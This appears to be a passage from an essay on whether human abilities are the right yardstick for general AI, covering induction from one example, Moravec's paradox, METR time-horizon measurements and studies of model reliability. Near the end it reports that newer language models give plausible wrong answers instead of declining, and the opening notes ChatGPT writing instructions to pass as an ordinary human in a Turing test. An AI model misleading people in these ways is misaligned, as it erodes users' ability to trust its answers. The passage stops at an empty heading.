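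The interrogators were mostly not looking for intelligence. Jones and Bergen found that they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. One of the more reliable reasons for judging a player human was that the player didn't know something. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because they thought an AI would not be so rude. In the instructions ChatGPT wrote for itself in the Finnish test, the aim was "not to appear intelligent or helpful" but to be believable as an ordinary person.

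### When one instance is enough

A single example is sometimes enough to support a general conclusion. In *A System of Logic* (1843), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill asked why one instance is "in some cases, sufficient for a complete induction", while in other cases countless agreeing instances prove very little. If a chemist we trust reports the properties of a new substance after one experiment, we expect every sample to behave the same way. But Europeans had seen a great many swans, all of them white, before they came across black ones in Australia. Mill thought that anyone who could explain this difference would have solved the problem of induction, which is what entitles us to draw general conclusions from particular cases.

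In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologist Richard Nisbett and colleagues studied how people generalise from examples. They asked students to imagine exploring a little-known Pacific island and finding an unfamiliar metal, bird and tribe. The students learned about one, three or twenty instances, and estimated what share of all such things on the island would have the same property. After one sample of the metal that conducted electricity, they expected nearly all of it to conduct. After one obese islander, they expected fewer than half of the tribe to be obese. They were much more willing to generalise from one islander's skin colour. Their willingness to generalise depended on how much they thought that kind of thing varied in that property.

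That belief can't come from the single instance alone. The students had met other metals, and anyone who knows some chemistry also knows why samples of the same metal behave alike. We have no similar background for intelligence, because we know of no other intelligence with the full human range and there is no agreed theory of what intelligence requires. French suggested that philosophers of AI may need such a theory more than they need a test. Until we have that theory, we can't say whether intelligence as a whole resembles the metal or the tribe, but we can ask about one property at a time.

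Some properties of human intelligence are plausibly shared by other intelligences, because there are reasons to expect them that don't depend on people. Any system with limited time and memory has to specialise to some degree, since it can't prepare equally well for every possible task. French argues that any intelligence also needs a network of overlapping concepts, though not necessarily the human one. Shoes, for instance, might count as food to someone who has not eaten for ten days. Seeing an analogy often depends on noticing that kind of overlap.

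Other human properties seem incidental to intelligence. The player in Turing's game took about thirty seconds to do a sum, but there is no obvious reason a thinking thing must add slowly. Emotions are harder to classify. They may be essential for directing attention and setting goals, or natural selection may have given them to animals for other reasons. Studying more people won't settle this, because all of them have both emotions and intelligence.

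It is tempting to reply that there are more than eight billion people, so we have far more than one example. Whether they count separately depends on the question. Statisticians usually measure the spread of *n* observations by their variance:

s² = [(x₁ − m)² + (x₂ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²] / (n − 1)

Here *m* is the average of the observations. With only one observation, the average is that observation, so the numerator is zero. The denominator is 1 − 1, which is also zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined. The spread may be small or enormous, and we can't estimate it from one observation without assuming something about it beforehand.

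Measuring a billion people gives an excellent estimate of how people differ from one another, but it counts as only one observation of how kinds of general intelligence differ. Similarly, someone who measured every seagull would know a lot about seagull wingspans but nothing about rotor blades, which are another way to fly. Crows, octopuses and language models add only a little evidence, since none is fully independent of us.

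The history of flight shows how a second, simpler example can reveal what matters in the first. According to Hayes and Ford, engineers discovered the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift, by experimenting with artificial wings rather than by studying birds, whose wings are too complex and flexible to suggest it. Once they had a theory of how it worked, they could easily recognise an airfoil in a gull's wing.

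### The brain as an existence proof

One example can show that something is possible. Demis Hassabis bases his case for the human standard on this point in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google. He defines AGI by the full range of human abilities because the brain is "the only existence proof that we know of so far" that general intelligence is possible. Minds that evolved for hunting and gathering invented the scientific method and built telescopes, jets and computers. He thinks we can't be sure a system is fully general until it can do everything we know the human brain can do.

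In mathematics, an existence proof shows that there is at least one thing of a certain kind. The number 2, for example, proves that there are prime numbers, which are whole numbers above 1 divisible only by 1 and themselves. But 2 is the only even prime. Someone who knew of no other prime, and therefore required every prime to be even, would reject 3, 5, 7 and every other odd prime.

The brain proves that general intelligence is possible, if human intelligence counts as general, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun disputes. A machine that matched the brain in everything would be at least as general as the brain, so Hassabis's test would never pass a machine that was less general. But a machine may not need to match the brain in everything to be general. Suppose a system could discover new physics, run a company and learn any language from a grammar book, but was hopeless at telling which of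 two jokes was funnier. By Hassabis's definition it would not be AGI, just as a helicopter fails the Seagull Test even though it flies well.

Hassabis could reply that he is talking about certainty. A narrower test might miss an essential ability that nobody had thought to include, and matching the whole brain would remove that doubt. This is a good reason to treat a complete match as the most convincing evidence of general intelligence, but making the match part of the definition would turn a sufficient condition into a necessary one.

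The standard is also higher than any single person could meet. Hassabis wants a machine to match what the brain's design has made possible, including the work of history's great artists, scientists and philosophers. His test is rather like lifting the 5,000-pound rock. It suits someone mainly worried about announcing AGI too early, and he does say that people should be "really scientific and sure about it". It is much less useful to someone who needs to know when machines will be able to transform an economy or do serious harm, since that could happen long before they match the brain in everything.

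### Whether intelligence was hard to produce

Knowing that intelligence is possible does not tell us how hard it is to produce. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a common argument that evolution produced human intelligence without aiming at it, so engineers who are aiming at it should be able to produce it more efficiently. This assumes that human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) ask whether our existence is evidence for that assumption.

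The difficulty is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because observers could only have seen some of the cases. Suppose that a quadrillion planets have life, and that intelligence arises on one in a thousand of them. A trillion intelligent species each look back at their history and find that intelligence arose on their planet. Now suppose that intelligence arises on only one in a trillion. There are just a thousand intelligent species, but each of them finds the same thing, because nobody is on the other planets to notice that intelligence failed to arise.

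We would therefore find ourselves on a planet with intelligent life whichever supposition was true. An observation helps us choose between two theories only if it is more likely under one than the other. This one has a probability of 1 under both, so if we thought the two equally likely before, we should still think so. Shulman and Bostrom make the same argument with a much more extreme contrast, between intelligence arising on most planets with life and intelligence arising on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, a 1 followed by a thousand zeros.

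Not all philosophers accept this reasoning, and Shulman and Bostrom compare two leading views. On the Self-Sampling Assumption, we should reason as if we were a random sample from all observers of our kind, and the argument above holds. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that, other things being equal, our existence favours theories that imply more observers. In the example, if intelligence arises on one planet in a thousand, there are a billion times as many intelligent species as on the other theory. Someone who also accepts the Self-Indication Assumption, and supposes that each species has about the same number of observers, should think the one-in-a-thousand theory a billion times as likely as the other.

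The extra assumption can outweigh almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom give an example in which all the other evidence favours, by a trillion trillion to one, the view that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve. Someone who accepted the assumption should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was not that hard. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will object to drawing such strong conclusions from so little evidence, so they also look for evidence that doesn't need the assumption.

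Abilities that evolved outside our own ancestry can provide some evidence of how readily evolution produces them. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation, which bats use to find their way by echoes, arises on every planet like ours or on only 1% of them. Finding it on Earth makes the first possibility a hundred times as likely as the second. No selection effect biases this inference, because our ancestors did not need echolocation and we would be here whether or not bats had evolved it.

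The same reasoning applies to the intelligence of crows, elephants and octopuses. Our ancestors had to become intelligent for us to be here discussing the matter, but we would be here even if octopuses had stayed simple. Yet octopuses developed memory, complex learning and tool use after their line split from ours. Shulman and Bostrom take such cases as evidence that evolving a fairly clever animal from one with a primitive nervous system was not extraordinarily hard.

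This evidence has gaps, as they acknowledge. Crow brains may work in a way that evolution could not extend to human-level thought, just as a program that beats everyone at chess may be of little use for anything else. All these animals also inherited a nervous system, which evolved only once, so the improbable event could have been the evolution of neurons. And no other living species has human-level intelligence, so we have no second case to compare with the last stretch of our evolution. That might mean the last stretch was hard, or that the first species to complete it tends to prevent others from doing so by taking over the way of life that would have favoured them.

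For the last stretch of the evolution of human intelligence, Shulman and Bostrom consider timing, using an analogy from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and we hear about it only if every lock opens in time. One lock would normally take ten hours and another a million years. In the successful attempts, both will have taken about the same fraction of an hour, because we never hear about slower attempts. The time left at the end also tends to be about as long as the time spent on each hard lock. So if we know how much time was left, we can estimate how many hard locks there were, though not how hard they were.

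The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and it may remain habitable for roughly another billion. On this model, the evolution of human intelligence could have included only a few extremely improbable steps, probably fewer than eight, at widely spaced intervals. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one of them fell in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. The model doesn't limit how improbable a single step could be, so one freak event in that period remains possible. They conclude that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument", though without the extra assumption the support for it is moderate at best.

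AI now provides evidence that was not available in 2012. We could not have existed unless evolution had produced intelligence on Earth, but we would exist whether or not engineers had built a machine that could solve problems, so no selection effect of this kind explains their success. Some seventy years after the field got its name, AI systems can discuss almost any subject and prove open conjectures in mathematics. Building such versatile problem-solvers was evidently not extraordinarily hard for a civilisation that already had computers and an enormous record of its own thinking to train them on, though we do not know how hard it would have been without that record.

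## Why tasks seem hard or easy to us

According to premise 2 of the single-example argument, our ideas of which tasks are difficult come from human minds. A task is difficult only for a particular solver with particular resources, such as time, memory, tools and experience. Most adults can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but they can with pencil and paper.

Experience even affects which solution looks simple. In *Intelligence in animals, humans and machines*, Holm and Banerjee (2024) consider a program that learns to sort photographs of animals without knowing what an animal is. Cows usually stand on grass, so the simplest solution for the program may be to sort by background colour, and it may then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. A person who had never seen a cow would probably look at the animal, because people already know what an animal is.

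### Four meanings of difficulty

People who call a task hard may mean that it feels like an effort, that few people can do it, that it takes a person a long time, or that it requires a lot of computation, meaning many elementary steps such as adding two digits. The first three are facts about people, but the amount of computation a task requires need not be.

The schoolbook method for multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100 single-digit multiplications, one for each pair of digits, and roughly as many additions. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2000) estimates that people calculate at about one digit a second, so the whole calculation would take a person more than three minutes.

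Picking up a cup takes about a second, but it requires seeing the cup first. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates how much computation seeing takes, starting with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second, about five million times as many steps as the multiplication. That doesn't include recognising the cup or moving the arm.

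| Meaning of "hard" | Multiplying two ten-digit numbers | Picking up a cup |
|---|---|---|
| Effort a person feels | Considerable | Almost none |
| People who can do it | Few in their heads, most on paper | Almost everyone past infancy |
| Time a person needs | Over three minutes on paper | About a second |
| Computation | About 200 steps | About a billion steps for one second of early vision |

Multiplication takes people more effort and time than the cup task, but the cup task takes more computation. How rare the skill of multiplying is depends on whether people may use paper. With paper it is common, though it still feels like hard work. The computation figures have a weakness too, because they count the steps in methods that engineers already know, and someone might find a method with fewer steps.

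Multiplication feels hard partly because the brain is doing so much else at the same time. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) describes a clerk who has to ignore the smell of the ink, the noise down the hall and family worries, because one missed digit can ruin a calculation. Our ancestors needed to stay alert to such distractions, and a gatherer who dropped a berry lost very little. Moravec also calculates that if 10 billion of the brain's neurons became arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, a person could do arithmetic a million times faster than early computers. The effort we feel when we multiply therefore reflects how poorly the brain's design suits the task rather than how much work the task needs.

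The rarity of a skill is also a misleading guide to its difficulty, for a different reason: it compares people only with one another. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. Ege Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for the research group Epoch AI, suggests that our sense of a task's difficulty comes from how far the best people outperform the typical person. On this view, mathematics seems hard because a few mathematicians may be ten times as productive as their colleagues.

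### Moravec's paradox

Moravec wrote in his book *Mind Children* (1988) that it is "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. AI researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox.

Moravec recounts that the machines of the 1950s did arithmetic as fast as thousands of clerks. But the machines did only as well as a single human beginner when researchers programmed them to reason. When researchers gave them robot eyes and arms, the machines took hours to find and grasp a few wooden blocks, and often failed.

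Marvin Minsky noticed the pattern before Moravec's book appeared. His *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982) lists early AI programs by date. One proved theorems in logic in 1956, and another, by James Slagle, earned an A on a university calculus exam in 1961. A program for school algebra followed in about 1965. Terry Winograd's program, which could stack and rearrange children's building blocks, came only around 1970.

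Slagle's program contained about 100 facts, while Winograd's needed about 1,000, covering shapes, colours, space, time, words and grammar. Winograd's also needed more ways to combine these kinds of knowledge. Minsky concluded that an expert often needs only a small amount of knowledge, even if that knowledge was very hard to discover. Any student today can learn calculus, which Galileo saw the need for but could not invent.

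Minsky also met this problem first-hand in the late 1960s, when he and Seymour Papert set out to build a robot that could play with blocks, using a mechanical hand and a television camera. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, he recalls that the work took them and their students several years and hundreds of small programs. Some programs found the edges of the blocks, one recognised the robot's own hand, and others used touch to check what the camera seemed to show. The team also had to work out how to stop the robot from taking blocks out of the tower it was building. Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best."

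### Evolution, awareness and data

Moravec's own explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been refining perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. If he is right, machines should master our newest skills before our oldest. Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers are slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks.

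Erdil thinks a skill's age alone doesn't explain how hard it is for machines, because basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Natural selection refines a skill only if the skill also makes a large difference to survival and reproduction, and such a skill should vary little from person to person. Erdil therefore expects machines to take over tasks sooner when the best people far outperform the typical person after equal training. In December 2024 he predicted that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and research, along with software engineering and novel writing, before the work of plumbers, mechanics and surgeons.

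Minsky's explanation was that we have no conscious access to our best skills. He thought we notice simple processes that go wrong more than complex ones that work perfectly. He also suspected that thousands of unconscious "censors" block bad ideas before we have them, so we never see most of the work behind a sensible decision. Programmers could write rules only for what they could describe. If he was right, machines should struggle with any skill people can't put into words, whether old or new, but only while programmers have to supply the rules.

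That restriction matters because most AI systems now learn from examples. According to Moravec, programs that read printed text in the late 1980s relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters, and later ones learned the letters from samples. As late as 2013, the researchers Frey and Osborne predicted that automation would depend on programmers planning for every contingency. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* notes that generative AI overturned this prediction. Our lack of conscious access to how we see explains why programmers struggled with vision for so long, but it is little guide to what is hard for a machine that learns.

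A learning machine needs either plenty of examples or a way to check how well it has done. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine who won. A program that writes legal arguments has no comparable way to get quick, accurate feedback on millions of them. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suggests in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that this lack of "verifiers" may limit machine reasoning more than anything in biology does. If this explanation is right, we would expect machines to master tasks with abundant data or automatic checking first, however old the human skill is, and a new source of data could make a hard task much easier.

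The history of computer vision fits this explanation better than the evolutionary one. Sight is far older than language, but machines became good at recognising objects in photographs around 2012, about a decade before they could hold a fluent conversation. Defenders of the evolutionary explanation can reply that naming objects in photographs is only a small part of seeing. Conversation also fits poorly into Moravec's landscape. He put social interaction on the peaks beside hand-eye coordination, but language models passed the Turing test while robots still struggled with laundry.

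How hard mathematics is for machines depends on the theorem. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years, and Moravec took this as a sign that machines were starting to reach more difficult human skills. Another thirty years passed before AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse*. Narayanan wrote in January 2026 that AI could not yet replace human expertise in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research. Within the year, that judgement was out of date for at least part of mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof automatically, so his point about verifiers held up better than his forecast.

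The evolutionary and data explanations can both be partly true. Erdil argues that the human genome is far too small to specify the strengths of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so evolution can only have passed down a general design, some instincts and a way of learning. If that way of learning is especially good for perception and movement, people will need little experience to master them, and machines with worse methods will need much more.

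### Robots in late 2026

Robots directly test these explanations. A shortage of computing power no longer accounts for much of the difficulty of robotics. Moravec estimated in 1998 that matching the brain would take about 100 trillion instructions a second. Erdil estimates one to a hundred times that, which is similar to the power of a single advanced AI chip.

Machines already do some physical tasks better than people. Driving requires constant perception and control of movement, and Narayanan describes self-driving cars as much safer than human drivers. Humanoid robots can run and fight, but the real test is doing the laundry, according to the full title of The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026).

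*What is a humanoid robot?* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) estimates that manufacturers shipped about 16,500 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier. It also warns that videos of robots rarely show an ordinary working day. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports that one San Francisco company is betting that humanoids can clean cluttered homes. *Humanoid robots are coming* (The Economist, 2026) suggests that they may reach homes first.

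*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes trials in which robots made by the company Figure tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never seen before. The robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for robots running a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. The data explanation predicts this kind of improvement. But most adults could do these chores in an unfamiliar house with little trouble, so housework is still harder for robots than for us.

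The evolutionary explanation fits the contrast between sprinting and laundry less well, because running is ancient and folding towels is quite recent. But folding relies on sight and grip, which are also ancient, so the contrast isn't decisive evidence against the explanation. Automatic checking may explain the contrast better, since a computer can easily detect that a running robot has fallen over but has more difficulty judging whether a living room is tidy.

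### Whether the paradox was ever tested

Five years before *Mind Children*, the AI pioneer Allen Newell (1983) called it a "myth" that machines find higher reasoning easy and recognition hard. He traced the idea to a split between two groups of researchers in the 1950s and 1960s. One group worked on recognising letters, speech and images, often with brain-like networks. The other wrote programs that played games and proved theorems, and thought recognition was intellectually trivial by comparison. Each group had chosen tasks that suited its own methods, so comparing their results was not a fair test of which tasks were harder.

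Narayanan argues more broadly that nobody has tested the paradox by sampling all tasks and measuring how hard each is for people and for machines. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, and mostly avoid those that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting hit songs. They concentrate on tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, such as playing football, and tasks that machines do far better than people, such as searching the web.

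This is a selection effect, and it could produce the paradox even if difficulty for people and difficulty for machines were unrelated. In a hypothetical set of 400 tasks, with 100 in each of the four combinations of easy and hard, knowing that a task is easy for people would not help predict whether it is easy for machines. But if researchers discard the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that is easy for people will be hard for machines.

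Selection can't explain everything Moravec observed. He estimated that matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second, and that figure doesn't depend on which tasks researchers found interesting. Selection also doesn't explain why so many researchers were surprised. According to Moravec, people in AI laboratories commonly believed that the computers they already had could match any human skill with the right program, and work on vision proved them wrong.

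A weaker claim than the paradox survives these criticisms. The essay *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* argues that human and machine difficulty are poorly aligned rather than opposite. If so, our sense of difficulty is a poor guide to what is hard for machines, as premise 2 says, and reversing it would not give us a good one. Erdil also expects some connection between human and machine difficulty, because he thinks brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles. Researchers have begun to measure how strong that connection is.

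Treating Moravec's paradox as a law can also create false confidence. Narayanan points out that people cited computer vision as a standard example of the paradox until the breakthrough of about 2012. The main scientific ideas behind that breakthrough already existed when Moravec published his book. People who now assume that robots will improve slowly because physical skills are "hard" could be wrong in the same way.

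### Difficulty without a solver

Ranking tasks without referring to any particular solver would require stating each task exactly, choosing a way to count the work, and proving how much work every possible method requires, including methods nobody has invented yet. Computational complexity theory aims to do this by studying how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem. For example, the schoolbook method for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² single-digit multiplications, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work, whether a child or a computer does it. But this describes only one method, and faster methods exist for very long numbers.

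For some problems, the theory gives strong evidence about every possible method. Suppose a driver wants to know whether any round trip through a set of towns is shorter than a certain limit. There are 181,440 round trips through ten towns, and about 60 million billion through twenty. Clever methods avoid checking every route, but this is one of thousands of problems that computer scientists have proved to be "NP-complete". A fast method for any of these problems would give a fast method for all of them, where "fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Narayanan writes that there are strong mathematical reasons to think these problems will always be hard for AI. Those reasons apply equally to people, so this judgement of difficulty does not depend on using humans as the standard.

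But such results cover whole classes of problems as they grow larger, and they usually concern the worst cases. For one particular set of twenty towns, a program could store the shortest route and print it immediately. A program could do the same for any question with a fixed answer, so the theory can't measure the difficulty of a single multiplication or exam question.

Complexity theory cannot classify the task of picking up a cup until someone specifies which cups and surfaces to include and how much spilling to allow. Most tasks people care about have no such exact definition, so researchers have to find out how hard they are by comparing how particular people and particular machines perform on them.

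## How well human difficulty predicts machine difficulty

Premise 2 does little harm if the tasks that people find harder are also harder for machines. Researchers can check this by giving people and AI systems the same tasks and comparing where each fails. If the order of difficulty were identical for people and machines, each model would complete every task up to some point in the ranking and fail every task beyond it. A task's difficulty for people would not help predict a model's chances of completing it if the two rankings were unrelated.

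### Software tasks timed on experts

The best-known comparison comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script (a list of commands for a computer), takes about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

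Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts at these tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time themselves. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times.

The models succeeded less often at tasks that took people longer. The logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success. This means that success tended to fall by a similar amount each time a task's length doubled, whether from one minute to two minutes or from one hour to two hours.

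To describe each model by a single number, the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes an expert, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *h*/*t* is 1, its logarithm is 0, and *p* is one half.

Kwa and colleagues estimated that o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. With β at 0.6, roughly the average for these tasks in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the formula predicts the following results for a model with that horizon.

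| Time the task takes an expert | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 14 minutes | 86% |
| 28 minutes | 77% |
| 55 minutes | 65% |
| 110 minutes | 50% |
| 3 hours 40 minutes | 35% |
| 7 hours 20 minutes | 23% |

A horizon of 110 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. Human time is a good guide to how a model will do on a large batch of tasks, but a poor guide to how it will do on any one of them, because a model does not have an even chance at every task as long as its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

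How long a task takes people only partly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. If a model's chances depended only on how long a task takes people, its repeated attempts at the same task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases, but they did so in 83%. Tasks that take people equally long must therefore differ in some other way that makes a given model consistently succeed or fail.

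Nguyen and Fithian also found that human time predicts success unevenly. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models, so raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Over the full range from seconds to many hours, human time still strongly predicted success.

A likely reason is that longer tasks have more steps, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake about 60% of the time, but fifty steps only about 8% of the time. This applies to any solver that makes mistakes, human or not. But the number of steps is only part of what makes a task hard. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that AI can quickly finish some tasks that would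 take people a very long time, so the time a task takes people can't explain every gain in ability.

How well human completion times predict a model's success also depends on whose times are used. When METR gave outside contractors real problems from its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times and were worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A model new to a project is much like a contractor, so a task that takes an experienced employee ten minutes may be a two-hour task when measured by contractors' times.

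METR's tasks were also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer could score. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work. Among tasks that took people equally long, the models did worse on the messier ones.

### Other kinds of work

An hour of one kind of human work may be much harder for a model than an hour of another. METR's follow-up study estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. In early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in mathematics contests, science questions and programming. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen or a web browser. A model that could handle programming tasks that take people 100 minutes could therefore handle only computer-use tasks that take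 people one to two and a half minutes.

In one of those computer-use benchmarks, 75% of the failures examined were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks. Few people would think of clicking in the right place as a skill. Models were improving at computer use about as fast as at programming, but their computer use was about two years behind.

Some apparent measures of difficulty predicted machine performance poorly. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Longer videos may not be much harder for people either, since a person can skip to the relevant part. More surprisingly, the price clients paid for freelance programming jobs had no significant relation to whether OpenAI's o1 could do them.

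A much larger study covered ordinary office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations and collected answers from 41 language models. People with experience of each job judged whether a manager would accept the answers without changes and reported how long each task would take a person, usually between one and ten hours.

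The models' answers were acceptable 60% of the time. When a task took people ten times as long, that rate fell by only about 7 percentage points. If it had fallen as steeply as it typically does on METR's software tasks, it would have dropped from 60% to about 17%. In roughly half of the job families (broad groups of related occupations), human time had no detectable effect.

Part of this contrast may come from the method. Workers' estimates of how long a task takes are less accurate than measured times, and the errors would hide some of the real effect. The researchers had also removed tasks that GPT-4 rated as ones where language models would save little time, which may have excluded many of the hardest. Even so, the contrast is large. A long office task may require more of the same kind of work, such as a longer report, whereas a long software task often requires every part to function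 together.

*The "Length" of "Horizons"* raises a deeper doubt about whether one unit can measure every kind of difficulty. Shovelling a canal across Mexico, factoring a number with a trillion digits and persuading a head of state to end a war are all very hard, but for completely different reasons. A person or a machine could get much better at one without getting any better at the others.

### The estimates of 2026

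Time horizons grew so quickly in 2026 that METR ran short of tasks long enough to measure them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours on software tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The uncertainty range for that estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take people. By May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

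With so few hard tasks left, small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

In November METR published results from a new task set that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

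The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. But a consistent timing error as large as the differences in speed between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's method leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Much of the uncertainty in the mach­ine horizons therefore comes from uncertainty about human performance.

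Timing experts is also slow and costly, so *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human completion times from models' performance instead. This could make it cheaper to estimate how long a new benchmark's tasks would take people, but it could not test whether human and machine difficulty agree, because the prediction assumes that they do.

Human and machine difficulty agree least on METR's new open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Designing a test often takes an expert far less than a working week, and GPT-6 Astra could manage software tasks that long, so task length alone doesn't explain these failures.

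### No level easy enough to be safe

Even if human difficulty strongly predicts machine difficulty, a machine may still be unreliable on easy tasks. Lexin Zhou and colleagues studied this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They tested three families of language models, up to GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information.

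For each kind of question, the researchers measured difficulty by a feature that makes it hard for people, such as the number of digits to carry in an addition or letters in an anagram. They also asked people how difficult the questions seemed. The models failed more often on questions that people found harder, but they made errors at every level of difficulty. Larger and more refined models had improved mostly on hard questions and still got some of the easiest wrong.

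The human ranking of difficulty can mislead people who rely on it to judge models. If someone who can solve a hard equation makes a mistake with 17 plus 28, we assume it was a slip. Zhou and colleagues found no questions easy enough that the models could be trusted to answer them correctly. They also found that newer models were less likely to avoid a question they could not answer and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer, which people checking the answers often accepted as correct.

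These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and their error rates no longer describe the best systems. The study's distinction still matters, because a model's average success rate can fall steadily as tasks get harder for people even if it still fails some easy ones. GPT-5 showed the same pattern in METR's results, failing completely at some tasks and succeeding completely at others that took people just as long.

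In 2025 *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, by Zhou and a larger group, replaced the single ranking with 18 scales for demands such as attention, logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of a particular field. Written guidelines define each level of a scale, and a language model used them to rate thousands of questions from existing benchmarks. The researchers then estimated the highest level of demand each of 15 models could meet on each scale.

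Suppose one question asks for the date of an obscure battle, another requires keeping track of twelve objects as they move around a room, and only one person in a hundred can answer each. The two questions are equally hard for people, but for a model trained on nearly every history book, the first may be trivial and the second hard. Separate scales for knowledge and spatial reasoning would show this difference.

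The ratings helped the researchers predict which questions a model would answer correctly. Predictors that used the ratings worked better than those trained on the text of the questions, especially for kinds of task that were not in the training data. This suggests that much of the disagreement between human and machine difficulty is systematic. The scales still describe demands that people recognise, because people wrote the guidelines, but using them no longer requires assuming that a solver who is strong on one demand is equally strong on the rest.

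### Puzzles that people find easy

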